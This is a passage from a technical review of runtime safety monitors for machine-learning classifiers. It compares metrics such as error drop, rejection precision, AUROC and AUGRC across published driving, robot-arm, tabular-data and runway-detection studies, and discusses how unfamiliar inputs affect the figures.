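| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 5 of 13 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 3 of 13 |
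| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 11 of 13 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0 of 13 |

The fuzzy monitor rejected the same 3.2% of pictures as before, but none of them contained a hazardous miss. All of its rejections were therefore false alarms by the second count, although more than half were useful by the first.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. The naive Bayes and neural network rows appear to be fractions of about 2,290 pictures, and the other rows fractions of 2,626. With these picture counts, the totals correspond to 13 hazardous misses in every row except the random monitor's, and that exception remains unexplained.

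Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without reducing availability. The hazardous misses don't support the claim about safety, because the monitor caught none of the 13. Having no monitor would give the same result, at an Availability Cost of zero. Salvi and colleagues argue that little hazard was left to remove, since they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector does badly. That explains why the figures are small, but not why the monitor caught none of the misses. The neural network caught 11, but it rejected 77% of the pictures, and random rejection at that rate would catch about 10. Thirteen misses are too few to rank the monitors.

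### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A simulator can also replay the same situation with and without a response to the alarm. In *Dual Stress* (2026), the experimenters repeated 85 scenarios with a simulated vehicle, applying full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the vehicle avoided the crash in all but three. They had not yet run a control in which the vehicle brakes equally hard at times without an alarm, so the result does not show how much the alarm contributed beyond the braking itself.

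*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors for simulated robot arms with never intervening. An alarm stops the arm, resets the scene and restarts the task. On one set of tasks, 13.7% of attempts fail, all by reaching the 220-step limit. Each reset carries a penalty of 1, and the penalty per step is set so that a typical successful attempt totals 0.1.

With these costs, even a perfect detector has little to gain. Stopping a doomed attempt at once saves 220 steps, worth about 0.23 resets. An unnecessary reset costs 1, plus about 0.30 to complete the task again, minus about 0.06 for the time saved by stopping early, which makes 1.24. If f is the share of successful attempts that the detector interrupts, it breaks even when:

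0.863 × f × 1.24 = 0.137 × 0.23

This gives f = 0.029. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report a range of 2.8% to 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms occur. One real monitor detected 88% of the failures, but only at step 133 on average, so its acceptable false-alarm rate was 1.0% of successful attempts, while its actual rate was 7.25%.

They then scored 15 combinations of monitor and test set with five common measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening. When the arm responded to the same alarms with a scripted recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but the main test sets still showed no clear benefit.

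This result depends on how much harm a failure does. In these simulations a failed attempt, even one the monitor misses, only wastes time. If the arm could drop something on a person, a monitor with the same figures might be well worth having. For software agents built on language models, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) finds a similarly small maximum benefit. Even perfect prediction of failures gains at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent can disrupt a run that was going well.

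### The price of the system view

The four outcome probabilities require only predictions, correct labels and the monitor's decisions. The system metrics also require a model of everything that happens afterwards. The simulated brake shows how much one assumption in that model can change the score. A simulator may also leave out threats found on real roads. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls the effect of perception errors on the entire system's safety "an unsolved problem".

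The results also come from one system in one set of conditions. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another classifier or in another application. Popov and Strigini explain that a test with artificial faults can predict performance in real use if the mix of faults is the same. For example, engineers can test a computer's resistance to cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. This makes faults more frequent but should leave their mix unchanged, so the measured coverage should still apply. If the experimenters choose the faults themselves, the real mix may be different, and the real coverage could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 1. The smoke and rain in the CARLA experiment are faults that the experimenters chose. Simpler metrics have the same problem, because coverage is one of them.

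Defenders of component figures can reply that engineers need them to estimate the risk of the whole system. For example, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) feeds perception failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 into a model of traffic hazards, and visibly more accidents occur at 1 in 1,000. Failures can lead to serious accidents when the situation calls for fast braking and to minor ones when slow braking is enough.

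Salvi and colleagues make a similar calculation for a car approaching a stopped one. They use a miss rate of 0.232 per camera frame. They assume one stopped car every 500 meters, a speed of 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, so the chance of meeting a stopped car is about 0.0022 per frame. They also assume that every miss causes a crash:

0.232 × 0.0022 × 1 = 0.00051

At 36,000 frames per hour, this would mean about 18 crashes an hour. The result is absurd because they chose a cautious value for the last factor. They say the car's tracking software loses an object only after 9 missed frames in a row, and a crash requires another 5 missed frames. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because darkness or fog lasts much longer than 14 frames. If they were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.232 to the 14th power, or about one in a billion.

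The true risk lies somewhere between these extremes, and the evaluator cannot tell where from the miss rate per frame. They need to know how often the detector misses a stopped car 14 times in a row. This rate still describes only the detector, but the evaluator has to analyze the whole car to know that it is the rate to measure.

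## Whether a monitor can be scored apart from its classifier

Someone who develops a monitor for use with many classifiers would like to give it a single score. Many papers treat the monitor as an error detector and measure how well it separates wrong predictions from right ones. For example, *DOCTOR* (2021) describes a detector that works with any pre-trained network, and reports that it cuts the false rejection rate (the share of right predictions that a monitor rejects, φc/α) by up to 4%. Other researchers argue that a score is meaningful only for a classifier and its monitor together, because each classifier makes its own errors and a monitor may find some kinds of error more easily than others.

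### The AUROC of a monitor

The most common score for an error detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right predictions that the monitor accepts (αw/α) against the share of wrong predictions that it accepts (εw/ε) as its threshold moves from strict to loose. A good monitor accepts most of the right predictions before it accepts many wrong ones, so its curve rises steeply and the area under it is large. This area equals the probability that a random right prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is the A in the formula for the AUGRC. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random rejection scores 0.5 on average.

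Ranking A of the ten predictions used earlier has errors in second, ninth and tenth place. Of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, the correct one has the higher confidence in 15, so the AUROC is 0.71. For ranking B, the count is 12 of 21, which gives an AUROC of 0.57.

Some papers report a single point on the curve, such as the false positive rate at 95% recall. What this figure means depends on which predictions count as positive. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) counts correct predictions as positive, so the figure is the share of errors that get through when the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) counts errors as positive, so the figure is the share of correct predictions lost when the monitor rejects 95%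 of errors. The AUROC is the same under both definitions.

A monitor's AUROC depends on the classifier, because changing the classifier changes which predictions are errors. It does not depend directly on how many errors the classifier makes, since each axis of the curve is a share within one column of the table of outcomes.

### A worse classifier with a better score

Suppose the classifier in ranking A gets worse, so that its eighth prediction is also wrong, while all the confidence scores stay the same. There are now 24 pairs, and the right prediction has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.79. The table shows the results when a monitor rejects the three least confident predictions.

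| | Original classifier | Worse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ten predictions | 3 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Error drop | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Rejection precision | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Right answers passed on | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers passed on | 1 | 1 |

Both systems give the user the same seven labels. Yet the error drop and the rejection precision are both higher with the worse classifier, because it gets one of the rejected predictions wrong that the better classifier gets right. These two ratios, which the Florence group recommends, therefore share this weakness with the AUROC. The residual misclassification probability, εw, and the rejection probability, φ, are the same for both systems, and so is a cost calculated from them. If the monitor accepted eight or more predictions, the worse classifier would deliver one more wrong answer, so it is not better at any threshold.

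Ding and colleagues did the same with a real network. They trained a DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 photographs. They then created less accurate versions of it by counting its least confident correct predictions as errors. All the figures below are percentages.

| Right predictions turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
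| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

The AUPR is the area under a plot of rejection precision against error drop. It more than doubles from the first row to the last, although the last version makes 300 more errors and is no better at any threshold. The AUROC also improves. Only the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, gets worse, as it should. Ding and colleagues warn that the AUROC and AUPR implicitly encourage researchers to make their classifiers less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues note that a score much like the AUPR is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

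The evaluator can correct the error drop by comparing εw with the error rate of the original classifier instead of the altered one. In the example with ten predictions, this gives (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3, or 0.67, for both systems.

### Monitors that change the classifier

Defenders of separate scores can reply that nobody makes a classifier worse on purpose, and that it is fair to compare monitors on the same finished classifier. Ding and colleagues accept the second point. They also prove more generally that, when two systems have equal accuracy, one is at least as good at every point of the ROC curve exactly when it is at least as good at every point of the risk-coverage curve. The AUGRC also ranks such systems in the same order as the AUROC, because accuracy is the only other quantity in its formula. Researchers who leave the classifier unchanged can therefore use the AUROC to rank their monitors.

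However, many methods that produce confidence scores also change the classifier's training or its answers. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Three methods assign identical confidence scores to the same pictures, but each leaves the classifier with different errors, so their AUROCs differ greatly. The method that lowers the classifier's accuracy gets the highest AUROC.

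Jaeger and colleagues found a real case in ConfidNet, a method that adds a second network to estimate how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. ConfidNet's developers had reported a better AUROC than a method based on dropout, which averages many runs of the classifier with random parts switched off. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result, but noticed that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 75.5% with dropout and 73.3% with ConfidNet. The AURC, which takes accuracy into account and is better when lower, was 0.067 with dropout and 0.073 with ConfidNet. Dropout also had the better AURC on CIFAR-10, but only by about 2%.

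The effect of such a method can depend on the classifier. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures, dropout lowered the AURC of a convolutional network from 0.062 to 0.053, but raised that of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, from 0.086 to 0.113. The convolutional network's accuracy rose by about one percentage point, while the transformer's fell by about five.

The AUROC can be a poor measure of the whole system even when the monitor works the same way on both classifiers. The next table uses accuracy and AUROC figures from Jaeger and colleagues for a monitor that relies on the classifier's highest probability. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The last column shows the average of εw over all coverages, in errors per 1,000 inputs, calculated with the earlier formula.

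| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 94.35% | 93.73% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 98.76% | 94.90% | 0.7 |
| SVHN, convolutional network | 96.09% | 92.87% | 3.4 |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 97.30% | 88.14% | 3.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the AUROCs differ by only about one point, but the system with the transformer lets through one seventh as many errors because the transformer makes fewer to begin with. On SVHN, the monitor looks much better with the convolutional network, but the two systems perform almost equally well because the transformer's higher accuracy makes up for the monitor's worse ranking of its errors.

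Even if a monitor can be scored only together with its classifier, researchers still have to choose which score to use. Jaeger and colleagues recommended the AURC because it weighs accuracy against error detection in a way they considered natural. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, a team that included Jaeger, rejected that weighting and proposed the AUGRC. Ding and colleagues had claimed that accuracy, AUROC and AUPR together would not show which system is best, but accuracy and AUROC are enough to calculate the AUGRC.

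### One input checker on five classifiers

Khokhar and colleagues in Florence tested this more directly in their 2025 study of fail-controlled classifiers, because they combined the same monitors with several classifiers. They used a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, logistic regression and naive Bayes on the CICIDS18, MetroPT and ARANCINO datasets.

The monitors were an input check, an output check with a threshold of 0.8, and a safety wrapper that combines the two. For the input check, the experimenters tried both Extra Trees and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates classes with a straight boundary.

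With two input checkers, this gives five monitors for each classifier, or 25 monitored classifiers, each tested on all three datasets. The input checker never looks at the classifier's answer, so it rejects exactly the same records whichever classifier it guards. The Extra Trees checker rejects 22.2% of the CICIDS18 records and 12.6% of the MetroPT records. Its scores are nevertheless very different:

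| Classifier | CICIDS18: ε | Error drop | Rejection precision | MetroPT: ε | Error drop | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.123 | 0.793 | 0.441 | 0.126 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Random forest | 0.123 | 0.793 | 0.441 | 0.126 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| XGBoost | 0.123 | 0.793 | 0.440 | 0.126 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Logistic regression | 0.245 | 0.209 | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.835 | 0.996 |
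| Naive Bayes | 0.269 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.665 | 0.799 |

On CICIDS18, the error drop ranges from 0.058 to 0.793, a factor of nearly 14. The checker rejects 222 of every 1,000 records. The decision tree misclassifies about 98 of those, logistic regression about 51 and naive Bayes about 16.

The pattern depends mainly on where each classifier makes its errors, and much less on whether the checker resembles the classifier. Extra Trees is built from decision trees, like the first three classifiers, but the LDA checker, which contains no trees, shows almost the same pattern. On CICIDS18, the LDA checker's error drop is 0.719 with each of the three tree-based classifiers, 0.221 with logistic regression and 0.060 with naive Bayes.

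On MetroPT, rejection precision and error drop both exceed 0.99 with the tree-based classifiers. With logistic regression, the checker rejects the same records and nearly all of them are still errors, for a rejection precision of 0.996. The error drop falls to 0.835 only because logistic regression makes about 25 more errors per 1,000 on other records, so the rejected records account for a smaller share of all errors.

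### One threshold on five classifiers

The output check varies even more between classifiers. On CICIDS18, a threshold of 0.8 rejects 62.1% of logistic regression's predictions and removes 93.1% of its errors. With any of the other four classifiers, it rejects at most 0.1% of predictions.

The decision tree is the extreme case. A tree applies a series of tests to an input until the input reaches an endpoint, or "leaf", and then outputs the share of training examples at that leaf that belonged to each class. If training continues until every leaf contains only one class, the predicted class always has a share of 1, even when the prediction is wrong, so every threshold up to 1 accepts every input. A safety wrapper on such a tree therefore gains nothing from its output check, which is why it performs exactly as well as its input check alone in the 2025 results.

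Khokhar and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8. In 2024 the group set a separate threshold for each classifier, which can help only when the probabilities vary.

Neural networks can have a milder form of this problem because computers store numbers with limited precision. A network may calculate a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so the monitor can't rank two such predictions by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that, with the common 32-bit number format, this rounding affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 85.9% in that format and 94.9% in the more precise 64-bit format. Changing only the number format made a larger difference than many papers report between competing monitors.

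### Errors in common

A monitor that compares the classifier with a second classifier cannot have its own error drop, because the drop depends on both classifiers. Suppose there are only two classes, and the monitor rejects a prediction whenever the two classifiers disagree. An error then gets through only when both are wrong, so εw is the probability that both are wrong on the same input, which the Florence study calls the double fault.

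The second classifier's accuracy does not determine how many errors the monitor removes. If each classifier is wrong on 12% of inputs, the double fault can be anywhere from 0%, where they never make the same error and the monitor removes every error, to 12%, where they always make the same error and the monitor removes none.

The study also measures the double fault for pairs of monitored classifiers, along with the double reject, the probability that both reject the same input. It uses these figures to choose which monitored classifiers to combine into larger systems. For example, a random forest with an LDA input check and XGBoost with an LDA safety wrapper have residual misclassification probabilities of 0.027 and 0.026, averaged over the three datasets. Their double fault is about 0.03, so they miss nearly the same errors, and combining them would achieve little. Logistic regression with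 an Extra Trees wrapper has a similar residual misclassification probability of 0.029, but its double fault with the XGBoost system is only about 0.01, which makes this the more useful combination, although the individual scores don't show it.

### SPROUT, a monitor for any classifier

The Florence group's most ambitious attempt at a general monitor is SPROUT, which Zoppi and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Khokhar and colleagues extended in 2026. It can calculate nine measures of uncertainty:

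- Two use the classifier's probabilities: how far the highest one is from 1, and how evenly they are spread over the classes.
- Two use the input: how many of its features lie outside their usual range, and how badly a neural network rebuilds it.
- One is the comparison with the nearest training examples described earlier.
- Four use other classifiers. One takes the uncertainty of a naive Bayes model. The rest measure agreement with a single other classifier, with a group of them, or with several copies of a simple classifier trained on different parts of the data.

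A final classifier, the adjudicator, uses these numbers to decide whether to accept or reject the prediction. To train it for tabular data, the researchers ran nine types of classifier on 26 datasets and recorded the measures for each prediction and whether it was wrong. This gave more than 13 million examples. The best adjudicator was a random forest with 30 trees.

The adjudicator receives only the measures of uncertainty, not the original input, so in principle it can work on a new problem without further training. However, most of the measures need training data from the new problem.

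The 2026 benchmark covers 31 tabular and 4 image datasets. The tabular data include network attacks, attempts to fool biometric sensors, failing hardware and connected devices. The researchers trained five versions of the tabular adjudicator, each time holding out five datasets for testing. For images, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth.

In the published charts for classifiers trained on labeled tabular data, εw is always below 0.1, although some classifiers have error rates of up to about 0.4. SPROUT also stopped every error of logistic regression on SDN20, although the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. On images, it removed 80% of AlexNet's errors on pictures of food, and on CIFAR-10 it caught almost all the errors with few rejections.

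Errors fell only slightly on two other image datasets, Flower and FER2013 (pictures of facial expressions). However, a simple safety wrapper in the 2025 study removed 89.6% of the errors of another image network, VGG11, on FER2013. The comparison is not exact, because that test included altered images and the wrapper rejected many predictions, about a third on average across three image datasets. But it suggests that monitors can find many of the errors on FER2013 if they reject enough predictions, and that the adjudicator, which was trained on other datasets, rejected too few.

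SPROUT also did less well with unsupervised classifiers, which learn without labeled examples. It at least halved their errors but left many in data from a simulated power plant. Khokhar and colleagues attribute this partly to the helper classifiers, which also had no labels to learn from.

### How general SPROUT is

Khokhar and colleagues estimated how much each measure contributed to the adjudicator's decisions. For supervised classifiers on tabular data, the measures of agreement with other classifiers account for about 87% of the total importance, and the nearest-neighbor measure for 0.4%. For images, agreement accounts for about 59%. SPROUT therefore largely detects disagreement between the monitored classifier and the other classifiers, so its success depends on how often they make the same errors.

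This makes the result for logistic regression harder to interpret. The helpers for tabular data include XGBoost, a random forest and a decision tree. If they are much more accurate than logistic regression on SDN20, SPROUT may find the errors of logistic regression just by comparing it with better classifiers. The owner would then be better off using one of the helpers as the main classifier, which would turn many rejections into correct predictions. Similarly, the monitor for AlexNet uses five newer image networks. A benchmark should therefore report how accurate the helpers are on their own, for example when their predictions are combined by a vote.

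The comparison should also include running time. With SPROUT, supervised tabular classifiers take about four times as long to run, and image and unsupervised classifiers take about five times as long. The owner could use the same time to run several classifiers instead of one with a monitor.

The tests also provide weaker evidence about new classifiers than about new datasets. The researchers kept the test datasets out of the adjudicator's training but used the same nine types of classifier for training and testing. They acknowledge that they cannot claim the results hold for other classifiers. A stricter test would also keep some types of classifier out of the training.

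### When the classifier keeps learning

Even with the same monitor and type of classifier, the classifier itself may change. Developers often retrain a classifier after it has been in use for a while, and the new version makes different errors.

Suppose a driving system makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 situations, and its monitor catches 80 of them. Further training removes 70 of the errors that the monitor would have caught. The system now makes 30 errors, of which the monitor catches 10. The error drop has fallen from 80% to 33% because the training removed only errors that the monitor could detect. The monitor is no worse than before, and 20 errors still get through.

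Suppose the training also introduces five new errors that the monitor misses. The driving system makes 35 errors instead of 100, so on its own it is much safer. But 25 errors now get past the monitor instead of 20, so the car as a whole is more dangerous.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a vehicle with a learned driving controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a round of training could make the controller safer but the vehicle less safe. A developer who measures a monitor once and assumes it will always catch the same share of errors could therefore overestimate the safety of a retrained system.

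The table from Ding and colleagues' experiment, read from bottom to top, shows the harmless version of this effect. As the network learns to classify its 300 easiest errors correctly, the AUROC falls from 98.08% to 93.71%, although the whole system improves. A lower monitor score after retraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system has got worse. To find out whether it has, the developer has to measure εw and φ again.

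### What would settle the dispute

The best test would pair many monitors with many classifiers on the same data and count all four outcomes for each pair. If each monitor scored roughly the same with every classifier, developers could publish its scores separately from any classifier's. If the scores changed but the ranking of the monitors did not, developers could still say which monitor was better.

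The 2025 Florence results allow a small version of this test. They include 15 comparisons between the Extra Trees and LDA input checkers, one for each pairing of five classifiers with three datasets. Extra Trees has the higher rejection precision in 13, ties in one, and trails by 0.002 in the other. It also has the larger error drop in 12, and in the other three LDA rejected more predictions. The scores of both checkers varied widely, but their order rarely changed.

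The ranking of different kinds of monitor can change with the classifier. With the decision tree on CICIDS18, the Extra Trees input check removes 79.3% of the errors and the output check removes none. With logistic regression on the same data, the output check has both a higher error drop (0.931 against 0.209) and a higher precision (0.367 against 0.231).

This evidence favors scoring the monitor and classifier as a pair, but it is limited because three of the five classifiers make very similar errors and there are only two input checkers. A larger experiment might find groups of classifiers that give a monitor nearly the same score, as the three tree-based classifiers did here. A developer could then publish one score for each group. For now, a developer can publish the range of results across several named classifiers, and a buyer needs to test the monitor on the classifier it will guard.

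## Whether unfamiliar inputs should count as errors, and what they do to the figures

A road-sign classifier cannot correctly label a photograph of a cow, because "cow" is not one of its classes, but it may well recognize a stop sign in thick fog. Both pictures may be unlike anything in the training data, and researchers disagree about whether a monitor is right to reject the foggy stop sign.

Much of the literature calls unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution". A cow among road signs is an example of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a new class. Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the input looks different but still belongs to a known class. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and tested on paintings of them.

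### Two ways to label a test

To score a monitor, an evaluator has to decide which inputs it should have rejected. With error labels, used in all the calculations so far, a rejection is right if the prediction was wrong. With novelty labels, a rejection is right if the input was unlike the training data, whatever the classifier answered. The same monitor can be scored both ways, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out. The two labelings differ in two of the four possible cases:

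| Input | Prediction | Error label | Novelty label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary | Wrong | Reject | Accept |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Accept | Reject |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Reject | Reject |

The second row is hard to defend in a safety-critical system. Jaeger and colleagues object that testing with novelty labels rewards a monitor for accepting ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They accept novelty labels for anomaly detection, where there is often no classifier whose errors could be counted. The two sides disagree mainly about the third row, a correct answer on an unfamiliar input.

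### The case for rejecting whatever is unfamiliar

Inputs from new classes clearly count as errors, since every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports the usual argument that a monitor should also reject inputs that belong to known classes but look different from the training data, because covariate shift tends to lower a classifier's performance a lot.

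Another argument for counting unfamiliar inputs as errors, even when the classifier gets them right, is that nobody has measured its error rate on them. An evaluator can measure the error rate on ordinary inputs because the test contains thousands of them. When a kind of input was missing from the test, a few correct answers on it are weak evidence that the next answer will be correct.

A developer can also reuse novelty labels after retraining the classifier, because those labels do not depend on it, whereas error labels change with every new version.

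### The case for counting only errors

A monitor that rejects correct answers makes the system less available, and a good classifier may classify many unfamiliar inputs correctly. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, therefore argue that whether an unfamiliar input should be rejected depends on whether the classifier is robust enough to handle it. They describe novelty labels as a special case of error labels, in which the classifier is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on shifted ones. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects to treating shifted images of known classes as novel, because doing so contradicts the aim of building classifiers that generalize.

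Existing novelty detectors reject many correct answers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven of them and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of shifted images that the classifier got right. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs often makes it less accurate on mildly shifted ones.

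It is also hard to decide when an input becomes "unfamiliar". Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps, and their image network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is an obvious boundary. If the evaluator sets it at the first step, the network still correctly classifies about four out of five of the "unfamiliar" pictures at that step.

We can calculate from these accuracies how a perfect novelty detector would score as an error detector. Suppose half the test pictures are originals and half are brightened, and the detector rejects exactly the brightened ones.

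| Brightness step | Error rate on brightened pictures | Error drop | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.196 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.448 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.621 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The detector makes no mistakes by its own standard, but it misses every error the classifier makes on the original pictures. At the first step, these are about a quarter of all the classifier's errors, and the classifier was right on about 80% of the inputs the detector rejects.

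Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector on 27 test sets, using two networks for each. When the unfamiliar pictures came from new classes, its rejection precision was always 1, as it must be, but its median error drop was below 0.93. Both figures were lower for altered pictures and for adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to fool the network.

They also compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on the labels. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of a network's internal values for each class and rejects any input whose values fall outside that range, clearly had the largest error drop of the six, but it did not stand out when they used novelty labels. Jaeger and colleagues found that, across many kinds of shift, the best method overall for detecting errors was to use the highest probability the classifier assigned to any class.

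Error labels may also help in building a better monitor. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. A novelty detector would treat all 50,000 as normal, but there is no reason to train an error detector to accept the 127 as safe. When the researchers left misclassified pictures out of Outside-the-Box's training, its average error drop rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68.

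### Two monitors on altered photographs

The same four researchers tried both labelings in the article that introduced Safety Gain. They trained a small network to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and altered the brightness of the 10,000 test pictures. One monitor used features from inside the classifier, and the other used features from an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures. They set both monitors to reject 30% of the training pictures.

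With novelty labels, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain. The first three rows below are the published results with error labels, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Classifier's features | Auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gain (φm) | 0.074 | 0.184 |
| Residual Hazard (εw) | 0.251 | 0.140 |
| Availability Cost (φc) | 0.154 | 0.304 |
| Rejection probability (φ) | 0.228 | 0.488 |
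| Error drop | 0.228 | 0.568 |
| Rejection precision | 0.325 | 0.377 |
| Accepted error rate | 0.325 | 0.273 |

The monitor built on the classifier's features rejects 22.8% of the pictures and removes 22.8% of the errors, the same share that random rejection would remove. The network's error rate is 0.325 with or without this monitor. The auto-encoder monitor removes more than half of the errors, but it rejects almost half of the pictures, and random rejection at that rate would remove 48.8% of them.

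Even this small advantage may come from recognizing altered pictures rather than errors. If half of the test pictures were unaltered and the auto-encoder monitor rejected 30% of those, as in training, the published totals imply that it rejected about 68% of the altered pictures, and that the network was wrong on 21% of the unaltered pictures and 44% of the altered ones. A monitor that rejected pictures at random within each half, at those same two rates, would catch 180 errors per 1,000 pictures, compared with 184 for the real monitor.

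This result is not unusual, although these were simple monitors on a weak network. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets with new classes, noise and other changes, and found the monitors no more accurate than a random one (*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*). Salvi and colleagues report the same for naive Bayes and the decision tree, two of the learned monitors in their driving study.

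### How the mix of inputs changes the figures

Even an evaluator who uses only error labels has to decide how many unfamiliar inputs to put in the test. Let u be their share. Ordinary inputs have error rate ε₁ and error drop d₁, and unfamiliar inputs have ε₂ and d₂. The overall error drop is the number of errors caught in both groups divided by the number made in both:

error drop = [(1 − u)ε₁d₁ + uε₂d₂] / [(1 − u)ε₁ + uε₂]

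Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, and its monitor catches 90% of those errors. On unfamiliar inputs, the classifier is wrong half the time, and the monitor catches only 30% of the errors. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the classifier makes 45 errors on ordinary inputs and 50 on unfamiliar ones. The monitor catches 40.5 + 15 = 55.5 of these 95 errors, an error drop of 0.58. If 200 of the 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the same monitor on the same classifier catches 36 + 30 = 66 of 140 errors, an error drop of 0.47.

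Unfamiliar inputs affect the figures so much because each group counts in proportion to how many errors it produces, not how many inputs it contains. In the first test, a tenth of the inputs produce more than half of the errors.

To calculate the other measures, suppose also that the monitor rejects 5% of the right answers on ordinary inputs and 10% of those on unfamiliar ones.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | 0% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
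|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification probability (ε) | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.500 |
| Rejection probability (φ) | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.114 | 0.200 |
| Residual misclassification (εw) | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.350 |
| Error drop | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Rejection precision | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Accepted error rate | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.084 | 0.438 |

As the share of unfamiliar inputs grows, the drop in errors gets smaller but the rejection precision rises, because errors are more common and a rejected input is more likely to be one. Someone who saw only the precision would think the monitor had improved.

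The first three rows are shares of all inputs, so they change linearly with u, as does any cost calculated from εw and φ. The last three are ratios, weighted by errors for the error drop, by rejections for the precision, and by accepted predictions for the accepted error rate. The area scores change too. The AUROC compares every correct prediction with every wrong one, so adding unfamiliar inputs adds comparisons, and the score can rise simply because the new errors are easy to tell apart from ordinary correct predictions.

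The error drop of 0.80 for the wrapped random forest on network traffic applies only to that test's mix of known and unknown attacks. If evaluators publish the four outcomes separately for each group, readers can calculate the figures for their own network.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

In their 2026 study of software that finds runways in camera images, Dario and colleagues combined monitors of three kinds:

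- The operating-condition monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal landing approach.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects it if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-error monitor looks at values inside the detector and rejects detections that fall outside the ranges seen in correct ones, much as Outside-the-Box does.

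The test had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was below 0.7, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Error labels can therefore involve an arbitrary boundary too, since the more common threshold of 0.5 would have lowered the error rate.

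The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | φ | Error drop | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Operating-condition | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.205 | 0.23 | 0.196 |
| Unfamiliar-input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.199 |
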